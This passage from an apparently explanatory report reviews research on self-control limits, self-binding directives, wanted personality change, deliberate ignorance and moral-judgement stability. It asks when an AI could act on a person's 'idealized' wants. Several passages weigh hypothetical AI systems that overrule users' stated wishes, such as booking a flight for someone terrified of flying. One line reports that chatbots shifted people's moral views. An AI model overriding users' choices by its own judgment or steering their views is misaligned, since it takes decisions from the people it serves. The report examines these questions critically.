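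A single tap on "protect me from my impulses" would therefore give an AI poor evidence of consent, because the person might want protection or might only like the sound of it.

Allcott and colleagues argue that their results are more trustworthy than the gym results. Their participants kept choosing limits for 12 weeks, long after any novelty had worn off, while the gym members decided once about an unfamiliar contract. People who set tighter limits were also more likely to report addiction and a wish to cut down. A different method, based on how much people valued the bonus, suggested they were more aware of their self-control problems than the limits did.

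This is a good defence, and the 12 weeks of continued use are especially convincing. But nobody offered phone users a device that would make them scroll more, so we don't know how many would have accepted it. An AI company could run this kind of check cheaply by occasionally offering users a pointless restriction and counting how many accept. It should also ask again after a few weeks, once users know what the restriction is like.

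### Asking doctors to refuse to listen

A self-binding directive goes much further than a phone limit. Someone with a recurring mental illness uses it to instruct clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. A person with bipolar disorder might ask in advance to be treated in hospital once they start giving away their savings, knowing that by then they will insist they have never felt better.

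Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with the condition in a UK online survey. About 82% endorsed such directives, which ask doctors to put the wishes a person states when well ahead of those they express when ill. Of these, 89% said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. They thought the wishes they express when ill come from the illness, so they didn't see the two sets as equally good.

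About 12% rejected the directives, and the rest were ambivalent. Many of the doubts were practical, such as how to write a directive clearly enough and whether anyone would apply it properly. Some who rejected the directives thought their wishes when unwell were still valid, or that overriding a refusal could violate their human rights.

The practical doubts are serious because a clinician has to decide that the episode has begun before the directive applies. The clinician could mistake ordinary anger, or a considered change of mind, for a symptom, and the person's protests would then seem like further symptoms. So the clinician acts partly as a trustee, even though the patient wrote the directive.

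The support is still impressive because people who have been through several episodes can compare their ill and well states from memory, whereas Railton had to imagine a fully informed version of a person. Their memory may be unreliable, though, and they were probably well when they answered the survey, so their answers largely leave out the views they would hold while refusing treatment. The question was also hypothetical, and people who volunteer to write about such directives may feel more strongly about them than others.

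These answers give little support to an AI that overrules everyday impulses. The justification for overruling someone was a marked change in their ability to think, with potentially terrible consequences. A commuter who taps on a story about a scandal may be tired or bored, but they can still think perfectly well.

### Who sets the limit and who can lift it

The arrangements people accept differ in how much control they leave with the person.

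| Arrangement | Who decides what to restrict | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal recommendations | A model, based on the person's answers | On a real service, ignore them |
| Phone limits | The person | Snooze (in most versions) or opt out |
| Gym contracts | The person, by accepting a target | Miss the target and pay the penalty |
| Self-binding directives | The person when well, with doctors judging when to act | None during an episode |

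People seem willing to give up the option of backing out when they expect to be unable to judge for themselves and the stakes are high. For milder temptations, most of the evidence comes from arrangements people could back out of, so we know less about how they would react to binding ones. Allcott and colleagues warn in their brief that people may regret a limit they can't relax and abandon the tool, while a limit that is too easy to relax hardly restrains them.

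Who chooses the goal also seems to matter. ScienceAlert reports a 2026 experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues in which 149 volunteers tried to use their phones less for 35 days. Phone use fell more on average among the 55 who could choose their own target. The experiment was small, but it gives an AI company a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to let users decide how much restraint they want.

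People need very different amounts of restraint. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add an average of 48 minutes a day to social media use, or 31% of the total. This figure comes from an economic model that relies on several assumptions, including one about how habits form. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A standard limit strict enough to help the heaviest users would annoy many others for almost no benefit.

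Some people may have no considered preference for an AI to enforce. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may want few limits because they haven't yet formed long-term views about how much social media is good for them. A parent who sets a limit for a teenager acts as a trustee, and an AI that set one would too.

The brief offers a useful test for which features of an app to restrict, based on what people would choose in advance. They would allow themselves more time with some features because they enjoy them so much, but would rather do without others that hold their attention in the moment. Both kinds increase use, so an AI can't distinguish them by counting minutes and has to ask people when they aren't tempted.

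Delays are a promising compromise between obeying an impulse and blocking it. Someone who has to wait two minutes before extending a limit will decide with a clearer head if the temptation fades quickly, and can still go ahead if they have a good reason. For the half-asleep commuter, the app could offer the budget report and make the scandal available two minutes later. That would give the commuter's earlier wish some force without the app deciding which wish is the real one. It isn't clear how long the wait should be. Allcott and colleagues were still analysing the different snooze delays when they published their brief in June 2026.

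## Do people want their fears and feelings changed?

Many people say they would like to be calmer, but they are reluctant to change feelings that seem central to who they are. Most would also refuse some information an idealized version of them would have. When two of a person's wants conflict, other people tend to think the one they morally approve of is the real one, and an AI's designers could easily judge its users' wants the same way.

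Fear is harder to judge than impulse. Someone who watches videos until 2 a.m. often wishes they had stopped, but a commuter who checks crime reports every morning may be needlessly frightened, may live somewhere dangerous, or may take pride in being careful.

### What people would change about themselves

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability. Anxious people score low on emotional stability. In *Goals to change personality traits*, Hudson and Roberts (2014) studied which of these traits people wanted to change. According to a later paper quoted by Good Medicine (2015), the share of participants who wanted to increase a trait ranged from more than 87% for extraversion to more than 97% for conscientiousness. If that range covers all five traits, more than 87% wanted greater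 emotional stability.

Figures this high suggest that the question was easy to say yes to. Anyone who would like to be slightly tidier probably counts as wanting to be more conscientious. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the five traits. That is lower than the earlier figure for extraversion alone, so the size of the majority probably depends on how researchers ask the question.

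Better evidence that people mean it comes from their behaviour. In three studies using daily diaries, Hudson and Roberts found that people who wanted more of a trait tended to show less of it from day to day, so they weren't just approving of how they already behaved. In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) followed people for 16 weeks and found that those who wanted to increase a trait tended to report increases in both the trait and the behaviour that goes with it. But participants rated their own traits, so those who hoped to become calmer, for example, may have paid more attention to their calm days.

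People are choosier about which traits they want to change than these percentages suggest. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted those 800 to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This held after accounting for how much of each trait a person already had, so it wasn't just because people thought they were honest enough.

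PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that in later research by Sun and other colleagues, people were more motivated to make moral improvements that would benefit themselves. The researchers asked about improvements people felt motivated to make, which may differ from ones they were already working on. London Business School's *People don't prioritise morality* summarizes this line of research as showing that we want other people to be good but have little interest in becoming morally better ourselves. The claim that we want other people to be good fits poorly with the answers from people's acquaintances, who also put moral change below change in anxiety.

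Several definitions of idealization include becoming more empathetic or less prejudiced. If these surveys are right, people are more likely to ask to be made less anxious than more compassionate. A designer who included compassion anyway would need a moral reason, because users' own wishes would be only weak support for it.

### Changing a feeling or ignoring it

People can want to be less anxious without wanting someone else to remove the anxiety. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their abilities and feelings. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as feeling comfortable in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

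Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the researchers' full ranking of 19 traits. Reflexes and rote memory ranked as the least fundamental, and empathy and kindness as the most. Relaxation, social comfort, mood and self-confidence were in the upper half. Self-control ranked below them, exactly in the middle, which may partly explain why people accept help with impulses fairly readily. The concern participants mentioned most often was authenticity.

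This seems to conflict with the finding that anxiety is among the traits people most want to change. But people answering a questionnaire about traits can imagine changing through their own efforts, whereas a pill would change them without that effort. Some people may also see anxiety as part of their character, which gives them a reason to refuse the pill, while others may think it hides their real character, which gives them a reason to take it.

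Riis and colleagues found support for this second possibility when they varied how a drug was advertised. When slogans presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self, rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. This suggests that people mainly object to becoming somebody else. But a company could also win consent to the same change by describing it differently, so if a person accepted an AI's offer to "let the real you out", their agreement would reveal little about whether they wanted the change itself.

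An AI could also leave a fear unchanged and choose as if the person did not have it. Suppose someone who is terrified of flying asks an AI to plan a visit to their sister, and the AI books a flight because they would fly if they weren't afraid. The worry about authenticity is weaker here, since the person hasn't been changed, but they will still be terrified on the plane. Railton's account avoids this result because a fully informed version of the person would be choosing for them as they actually are, fear included, and might well choose the train.

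Someone with a general wish to be calmer might want help getting over a particular fear, a decision that ignores it, or a decision that works around it. An AI would have to ask which.

### Turning down information

People often prefer not to know things that matter to them, even though adding information looks like the safest correction and full-information accounts of a person's good depend on it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, call this preference deliberate ignorance. They limit the term to cases where the information is free and the person cares about the answer, which excludes people who are merely busy or bored.

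In face-to-face interviews, 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain each answered ten questions about what they would want to know. The samples were chosen to match each country's population.

| Would you want to know... | "No" in Germany | "No" in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| When your partner will die? | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| What your partner will die of? | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| When you will die? | 87.7% | 85.4% |
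| What you will die of? | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| The result of a football match you are watching on a recording? | 76.9% | 70.4% |
| What you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether there is life after death? | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| Whether the sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| The sex of your unborn child? | 40.3% | 34.7% |

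Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything, though many of the answers would be useful. Someone who knew when their partner would die could decide how much to save and how to spend the remaining time together, and someone who knew their marriage would fail could prepare for it.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose events that seemed likely to make people prefer ignorance and left out ones where knowing could only help, such as next week's lottery numbers, so the percentages don't measure a general dislike of information. The sapphire question doesn't quite fit their definition. The test would cost €50 and the buyer couldn't return the stone, so some people may have declined the test to save money.

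People's answers may also change when the choice is real. The paper compares its results with two studies of expectant parents, who can easily learn their child's sex. In these studies, 31% of 210 Dutch women attending a prenatal test and 42% of 1,340 women and partners at a Boston hospital did not want to know, which is close to the survey answers. Refusal was less common for some medical tests. About 10% of Canadian adults with a family history of Huntington's disease declined a predictive test, and 20% of adults at risk of HIV in Malawi chose not to learn their result even when researchers offered them money. Nobody can yet find out the date of their own death, so the figures near 90% remain hypothetical.

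### Regret about knowing

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain deliberate ignorance through anticipated regret. In the gambles described earlier, people could regret missing a prize. Here they can regret having asked. Each possible answer makes learning it better or worse than staying ignorant, and the regret attached to a choice is

*regret* = *value of the better choice* − *value of the choice made*

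where both values assume the same answer turns out to be true. According to the theory, people choose the option whose worst possible regret is smaller. The paper suggests the following values for a 50-year-old who could learn when they will die, with ignorance always counting as zero.

| True answer | Value of knowing | Regret from knowing | Regret from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | −50 | 50 | 0 |
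| Average lifespan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long life | +20 | 0 | 20 |

Knowing could cause a regret of 50, and not knowing a regret of at most 20, so this person prefers not to know. In this theory, the choice doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. Suppose the person has a 5% chance of an early death and a 30% chance of a long life. On average, knowing would be worth 0.30 × 20 − 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 points more than not knowing, so someone who went by the average would choose to know.

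The theory also covers pleasant surprises, where knowing would spoil the suspense. It predicts that people who avoid risks will also avoid information, since a safe choice usually spares them regret. Participants chose between a sure sum of money and a lottery with an even chance of winning €100 or nothing. Averaged over the ten questions, those who avoided risk were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer not to know than those who took it. In 33 of 40 comparisons, people who bought optional insurance were also more likely to prefer not to know. So were older people. Asked whether they wanted to know the date of their partner's death, 87.3% of people aged 18 to 35 said no, compared with 92.3% of those over 50, for whom the answer is probably more urgent.

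These tests are indirect and the differences are small. The researchers didn't ask how much regret people expected to feel, and dread of bad news would explain the high refusal rates just as well. They also acknowledge that age could matter for reasons other than being closer to death. The theory may be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the refusals themselves.

Why people refuse information matters for idealization. If they overestimate how bad they would feel, their refusal is a mistake, and learning how others coped might change their minds. If they are right about how bad they would feel, an AI that insisted on informing them would harm them to correct them. Another possibility raised in the paper is that a smoker may not want to know what will kill them because they expect to go on smoking anyway, so the information would make them feel worse without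 making them healthier.

### Advice that gives the answer away

An AI could use information that the person has refused to hear. Railton's account allows this, since the idealized person could even want the actual person to stay ignorant. For example, someone could reasonably tell an AI to plan their pension using the best available estimate of how long they will live, but never to mention the estimate.

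Advice can reveal what it is based on. Suppose a newly married person has told an AI not to predict whether the marriage will last. If the AI thinks divorce is likely and advises against buying a house together, the person may guess why. If it leaves its prediction out of the advice, it isn't giving the advice that a fully informed version of the person would want. Users sometimes can't both stay ignorant and get fully informed advice, and they can only choose sensibly between the two if they know about this conflict beforehand.

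A single setting for all unwelcome information wouldn't work well. People who didn't want to know when their partner would die usually didn't want to know the cause either (the correlation was 0.82 in Germany). But correlations among the five questions about surprises and suspense averaged only 0.14. Someone's refusal to hear about their death is therefore a poor predictor of whether they want to know the sex of their child.

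### Which want is the real one?

Yudkowsky's and Frankfurt's examples both involve a person with two conflicting wants, one of which seems more truly theirs. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how ordinary people decide which one that is. People were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. In a second study, people's own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be. When someone's desires conflicted with their considered beliefs, people tended to attribute whichever side they thought morally good to the true self.

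Knobe's best-known example is Mark Pierpont, a man in the "ex-gay" movement whose beliefs conflicted with his desires. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's suggestion that people will disagree about who Pierpont really is, depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable. It also quotes a reply by the writer Noah Millman, who would bet that Pierpont himself thinks the "real" him is the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression come from him.

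*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults on whether people think someone's true preference lies in gut feeling or in careful thought. A further study in the supplement shows most clearly how much the answer depends on the observer. It asked 409 people about four characters who were torn over political or moral questions. Matt's gut feeling, for example, was to oppose abortion, but after long thought he felt he should support a woman's right to choose. Other participants read a version with the two views swapped. All participants then said how each character should work out what he or she truly preferred.

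| Participants | Character's gut favours the liberal side | Character's gut favours the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 56% "listen to the gut", 35% "think for a long time" | 35% "listen to the gut", 56% "think for a long time" |
| Conservatives | 32% "listen to the gut", 59% "think for a long time" | 62% "listen to the gut", 31% "think for a long time" |

In each case, a majority recommended the method that led to their own side's answer. Very few said the character should follow what other people do or advise, so participants seemed to think they were judging a way of deciding rather than its result.

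The 2022 surveys had already suggested that people expect long thought to favour their own views. The people judging Matt knew what the method would lead him to conclude, and their recommendations depended largely on that conclusion. But about a third of participants recommended the method that went against their side, so some people may value a way of deciding for its own sake.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that beliefs about the true self explain why people's moral views influence judgements that seem purely factual, such as whether someone is happy or has shown weakness of will. Idealization often aims to correct weakness of will, but an observer who thinks someone's willpower has lapsed may only dislike what that person did.

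### The same habit applied to oneself

People do this to themselves as well as to others. In the first experiment of *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, about 1,200 participants imagined either themselves or somebody else torn between gut and head over an action. Some actions were harmless, such as buying a sandwich, and others were wrong, such as stealing one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the person truly wanted to go ahead.

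The average was slightly higher when the gut favoured the action (3.44) than when the head did (3.18). Whether the action was wrong made a much larger difference. For somebody else, the average was 3.94 for harmless actions and 2.95 for wrong ones. For oneself, the gap was even wider, at 4.03 and 2.31.

People may flatter themselves, or they may be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they truly want to steal. They may also be right, since most people who consider stealing a sandwich probably don't want to be thieves. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, but it does show that a person's report of what they "really" want already contains a moral judgement. Someone who says "that wasn't the real me" about a prejudiced remark may be describing their values accurately but not their reactions.

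In another supplementary study, 200 people said what generally reveals a person's true preference in moral decisions. About 56% chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought and only about 12% chose "whatever is 'good' or 'right'". Few people, then, seem to notice how much their moral views affect their answers, so asking them how they tell a real want from a false one won't give an AI a reliable rule.

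### When people trust their gut

People also have views about which decisions call for reflection. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) begins with Charles Darwin, who listed reasons for and against marrying, with "less money for books" among those against. Many modern readers find this an odd way to decide whether to marry, but would think it a sensible way to choose a pension.

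Oktar and Lombrozo ran five experiments, each with 177 to 654 people. Participants thought that people should rely on intuition in some areas of life and on deliberation in others, and these views predicted how they said they would choose. The researchers then tested whether people favor intuition because it shows commitment to a choice or because it shows that the choice is authentic. Only judgements of authenticity varied between areas of life in the same way as participants' views on when to use intuition. When the researchers changed how important authenticity was to a decision, people's support for intuition and for advice from human experts or algorithms also changed.

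The results fit earlier research on people's own choices. Live Science's *When You Go with Your Gut, You Feel Like You* describes experiments by Sam Maglio and Taly Reich in which people who chose by gut feeling felt that the choice reflected their true self and became more certain of it. According to *Sticky Intuition* (2025), people also feel more ownership of intuitive decisions and are less likely to abandon them, even when their confidence has fallen. They see these decisions as expressing what they feel rather than what they know, and are less willing to revise them. An AI that offers someone new facts about their choice of partner may therefore not change their mind, even if they accept the facts.

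Deliberation had more support in a much larger study, *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends, or crowds* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2025). For six everyday dilemmas, 3,517 people in 12 countries chose between their own intuition, private deliberation, friends' advice and the wisdom of crowds. According to Refractor, deliberation was the most popular choice, followed by intuition, and people tended to think deliberation was the wisest. The two studies' findings are compatible if people think careful thought usually leads to better decisions, but that some decisions should express who they are.

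Few of those 3,517 people wanted outside help. Depending on the society, 9% to 22% preferred friends' advice and 2% to 12% preferred the crowd's. University of Waterloo's *People disregard advice when making tough decisions* reports that the preference for relying on oneself was stronger in highly independent societies than in interdependent ones. But intuition and self-reflection were more popular than advice in every society, so people who favour deliberation evidently want to do it themselves.

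Oktar and Lombrozo discuss a reason the philosopher L. A. Paul has given for making up one's own mind. Someone who relies on experts to decide whether to have a child may come to know which choice is best without understanding why it is best for them. Someone who relied on an AI's prediction of what they would want after reflection would lack the same understanding, even if the prediction was accurate.

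### Do considered wants have more authority?

In the true-self experiments, people sided with reflection when they approved of where it led and with feeling when they didn't. This weakens one common argument for giving considered wants more authority, which is that reflection reveals what people really want and that everybody recognizes this.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and most readers will agree that the killing isn't part of what Fred really wants. Suppose instead that Fred has reasoned his way to the conclusion that Steve must die, and only a feeling of horror, which he regards as weakness, stops him. On reflection, he wants to kill. Readers who still think the real Fred wants Steve to live are relying on their own view of murder rather than a general respect for reflection, and they can easily fail to notice this.

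Economists have had a related dispute. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped found behavioural economics, rejected economist Charles Plott's "discovered preference" hypothesis. He later endorsed "libertarian paternalism", which aims to help people keep to their "true" preferences. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Robert Sugden reports an email exchange in which he and Kahneman debated whether these positions were consistent.

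A good reply to the sceptical argument is that how people attribute a true self to others need not settle what they want done with their own preferences. An observer who decides which of Matt's feelings is the real one isn't affected by the answer, whereas someone who tells an AI which of their own desires to follow has to live with the result. A person can also regard a fear as entirely their own and still want it overruled. Someone who has always been afraid of dentists may consider the fear part of their character and ask their partner to book the appointment anyway.

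Riis and colleagues provide some evidence that people's judgements about what others should be allowed to do can differ from their choices for themselves. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. People also least wanted a drug to change the traits they thought were fundamental to the self. Beliefs about the self therefore seem to affect which corrections people will accept, though they don't fully determine them.

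The reply defends corrections that people choose for themselves. It is a much weaker defense of an AI that infers a user's deeper wants, or of a company that writes rules about which wants count as deep, because both are judging someone else, as the observers judged Matt. They could avoid some of the problem by asking users which of their wants to act on in a particular kind of situation, rather than which is authentic. Pierpont could say which to act on even if he thought, as Millman supposes, that both sides of the conflict were really him.

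## How stable are people's judgements about what to correct?

An AI can ask people which of their wants to act on, but the answers are of little use if people would answer differently next week. In repeated surveys about who should get a kidney, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, mostly on hard cases. Wording and order have affected people's judgements even when they had expertise or gave the question extra thought. In experiments published in 2026, chatbots shifted people's moral views. Most of this evidence concerns first-order judgements, such as who should get a kidney, and much less of it concerns whether people keep the same views about what they would like to want.

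Suppose the commuter tells the news app on Monday to hide celebrity gossip, and on Thursday to bring it back. At least four things could explain the change, and asking the same question again helps only with random noise.

| Explanation | What happened to the commuter | Effect of asking the same question many more times |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | They were distracted on Thursday | Reveals their usual answer |
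| Wording or order | Monday's question mentioned wasted time, and Thursday's mentioned enjoyment | Repeats whatever slant the wording has |
| A real change of mind | On Wednesday they decided that gossip on a train is harmless | Mixes old answers with new ones |
| Influence by the system that asks | On Wednesday the app's chatbot had defended gossip | May record the chatbot's view as the commuter's own |

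The app should ignore a distracted answer and respect a change of mind, but it can't tell them apart from two answers.

### Asking about the same patients again

The best measurements come from choices between imaginary kidney patients, like the ones Freedman and colleagues used. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 such choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks, with six of the choices appearing in every session. They swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of their details to make the repeated choices harder to recognize.

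In one of the hard choices, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B would gain 20. A had more elderly dependents and a healthier weight, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. About 63% of all answers favoured A. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the hard choices and at most 1% of the time on the easy ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six choices.

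Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, by between one and five seconds on average. Their answers were also less stable when the two patients scored about equally on the factors the person seemed to care about, which is when the choice mattered least by that person's own standards.

People rarely noticed that they were being inconsistent. After each choice, a window let them confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on the hard choices. An "Are you sure?" message in an app would therefore catch few of the answers that someone would reverse on another day.

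Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and up to five sessions, about two days apart. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. About a thousand others dropped out or failed attention checks, so those who remained may have been unusually careful. Each session included six repeated choices, which people saw twice.

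For each repeated choice, response stability is

*response stability* = *times the person gave their usual answer* / *times they saw the choice*

The rest is response instability, which averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the choice. It was lowest when nearly every factor favoured the same patient.

This measure makes people who waver a lot look steadier than they are, because the researchers compare each person's answers with a usual answer calculated from those same few answers. If someone saw a choice six times and answered by tossing a coin each time, on average 66% of their answers would match whichever answer came up more often. Their measured instability would be 34%, when it should be 50%.

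The other measure, model stability, concerns how a person weighs the factors. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session's 60 answers and had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the share of predictions on which the two models agree, corrected for chance:

*model stability* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

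If the models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This measure can detect changes that don't show up in the six repeated choices. Someone might always pick the same patient in those choices but start caring more about waiting time in the others.

However, models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions can differ even when the person hasn't changed, since 60 answers aren't enough to determine how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating people who always followed one strict rule. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated answers agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real people and 73% for models of two different people. Fitting the models could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. The chance correction in the later study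 doesn't remove this error.

### What repetition can and can't fix

Suppose someone usually answers A to a question, but 20% of the time they answer B for no lasting reason. Assume their answers are independent, so saying B today doesn't make B more likely tomorrow.

A model that knows the person's usual answer will always predict A, and it will be right about 80% of new answers. It will seem to be wrong a fifth of the time, although there is nothing more to learn about what this person thinks. Two sessions will match when both answers are A or both are B, which happens

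0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of the time. So a researcher who asked only twice would find that people contradicted themselves 32% of the time, even though they departed from their usual answer only 20% of the time.

Taking the majority of three answers helps. The majority is wrong if exactly two of the answers are B or if all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

That is about 10%, half the error rate of a single answer. More answers reduce it further, but only if the person's view stays the same. The last column of this table shows what happens if the person changes their mind after the last answer and B becomes their usual answer.

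| Number of answers | Majority is wrong if the person's view stays the same | Majority is wrong if the person then changes their mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 9 | 2% | 98% |

The more thoroughly an AI has established someone's old view, the more likely it is to be wrong about the new one. If the person changes their mind halfway through the questions, their answers will tend to split evenly between A and B, whether there are six or six hundred. Using only the latest answers would help if their view had really changed, but would waste good data if the earlier differences were only noise.

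It is also optimistic to assume that a person's repeated answers are independent. Two answers given on the same afternoon may reflect the same bad mood, so asking three times in one day gives an app less information than asking three times over a month.

### Have people changed their minds?

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in judgement, such as those that follow more experience and thought, from arbitrary ones, such as those due to tiredness or inattention. An AI should follow the first kind and ignore the second. The researchers looked for signs of both kinds by splitting people at the median on each measure of stability. This put 147 people in the more stable half on both measures and 153 in the less stable half on both.

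Many of the people who gave stable answers to the repeated choices came to rely more on their favourite factors over time. Practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading about eight factors and looked only for one or two. An AI should follow their later answers if they were learning, but their earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and also need people's reasons.

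They then trained models to predict people's choices. The models made more errors for people who were less stable on both measures than for those who were more stable on both. The difference in error rate ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-2, a small, old language model, when trained on everyone's answers together, to 16 points for a network trained separately on each person. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random departures. But random departures alone wouldn't make errors increase with time since training, as they did for the less stable group in three of four tests. Some of these people had therefore probably changed how they were choosing, for good reasons or bad.

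Noise and lasting change also produce different patterns over three sessions. If the answers are only noisy, half of the people who switch between the first and second sessions will switch again in the third. At a departure rate of 20%, only 24% of those who gave the same answer in the first two sessions will switch in the third. If the first switch reflects a real change of mind, people should mostly keep their new answer.

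Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, ran a similar test with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They asked 288 people, mostly in the UK, to rate six such acts on a seven-point scale, and asked again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings had moved from one side of the scale to the other. This figure isn't directly comparable to the kidney results because it compares only two answers. Under the assumptions above, it corresponds to people departing from their usual answer about 8% of the time.

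When 241 of these people answered a third time, those who had reversed a judgement before had about five times the odds of doing so again. This fits noise better than lasting change. About 16% of the participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for only 19% of the first round of reversals. The true share could be higher, since people may forget why they changed their mind or not notice that they did, but it would have to be far higher for most of the reversals to come from reasoning.

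People may change their minds more when someone asks them for reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar kidney decisions. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some judgements or said more information might change them. These changes look more legitimate than choosing a different answer when the same question is repeated, but another interviewer might have prompted different ones.

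Real changes of mind also cause trouble for an AI that tries to save time by basing each question on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) used simulated people to compare this approach with asking random questions. The approach still worked well when the simulated people wavered only on close calls. It did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when there were many factors and people changed their views drastically partway through, because the AI had picked its later questions to refine a view the person no longer held.

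### Order, wording and expertise

Someone who answers a question the same way every time may still answer differently when it is asked another way, so repeating the question isn't enough to show that their judgement is stable. Landy, Lemli and colleagues' *Moral preference reversals* found, in six studies with 719 people, that which of two acts seems more moral can depend on how researchers ask.

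*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether people who have thought hard about an issue are less affected. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They were given versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In one, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save them by pushing a hiker in front of it.

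Of all participants, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they read about the side track first, and 45% did when they read about the hiker first. The order did not affect the philosophers significantly less than the other participants. Among the philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the side track as equivalent to a more direct killing, such as pushing the hiker, in one order, and 56% did in the other. The difference was larger than among the other philosophers, but that could be due to chance.

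Wording had an even larger effect. In one example, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 32% of those who read how many people would be saved took the gamble, compared with 79% of those who read the same options described by how many would die. Some researchers think this is less irrational than it looks, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". But the wording also affected experts on these problems, who presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

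Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley problems, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first one, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Having a stable opinion beforehand, as 40% of the philosophers said they did about the trolley problem, didn't help either. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

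These results count against having an AI ask users to pause and think before stating their considered preference. They are less informative about long reflection, because a minute and a half alone with a puzzle is very different from a year of reading and argument. People who compared the two versions side by side might well have noticed the problem.

An AI could instead ask people about general rules, but the evidence is mixed on whether these judgements are steadier than judgements about particular cases. Participants also judged the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed it after seeing the dilemmas in one order and 62% after seeing them in the other, which is no clear difference. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a gap of 16 percentage points in an earlier study. The version of the dilemma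 also affected what philosophers thought of a different principle, about whether it is worse to harm someone face to face. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to general moral questionnaires were about as stable as their judgements about dilemmas.

The evidence on how wording affects people's judgements about what to correct is more direct than the evidence on how noisy those judgements are. In experiments by Riis and colleagues, an advertising slogan changed which of their own traits people were willing to alter. Softer wording may also be one reason fewer people accepted choice axioms in Bonn than in Ohio.

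### Defending an answer one never gave

An AI that keeps a record of someone's considered preferences could occasionally ask them whether the record is right. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, casts doubt on such checks.

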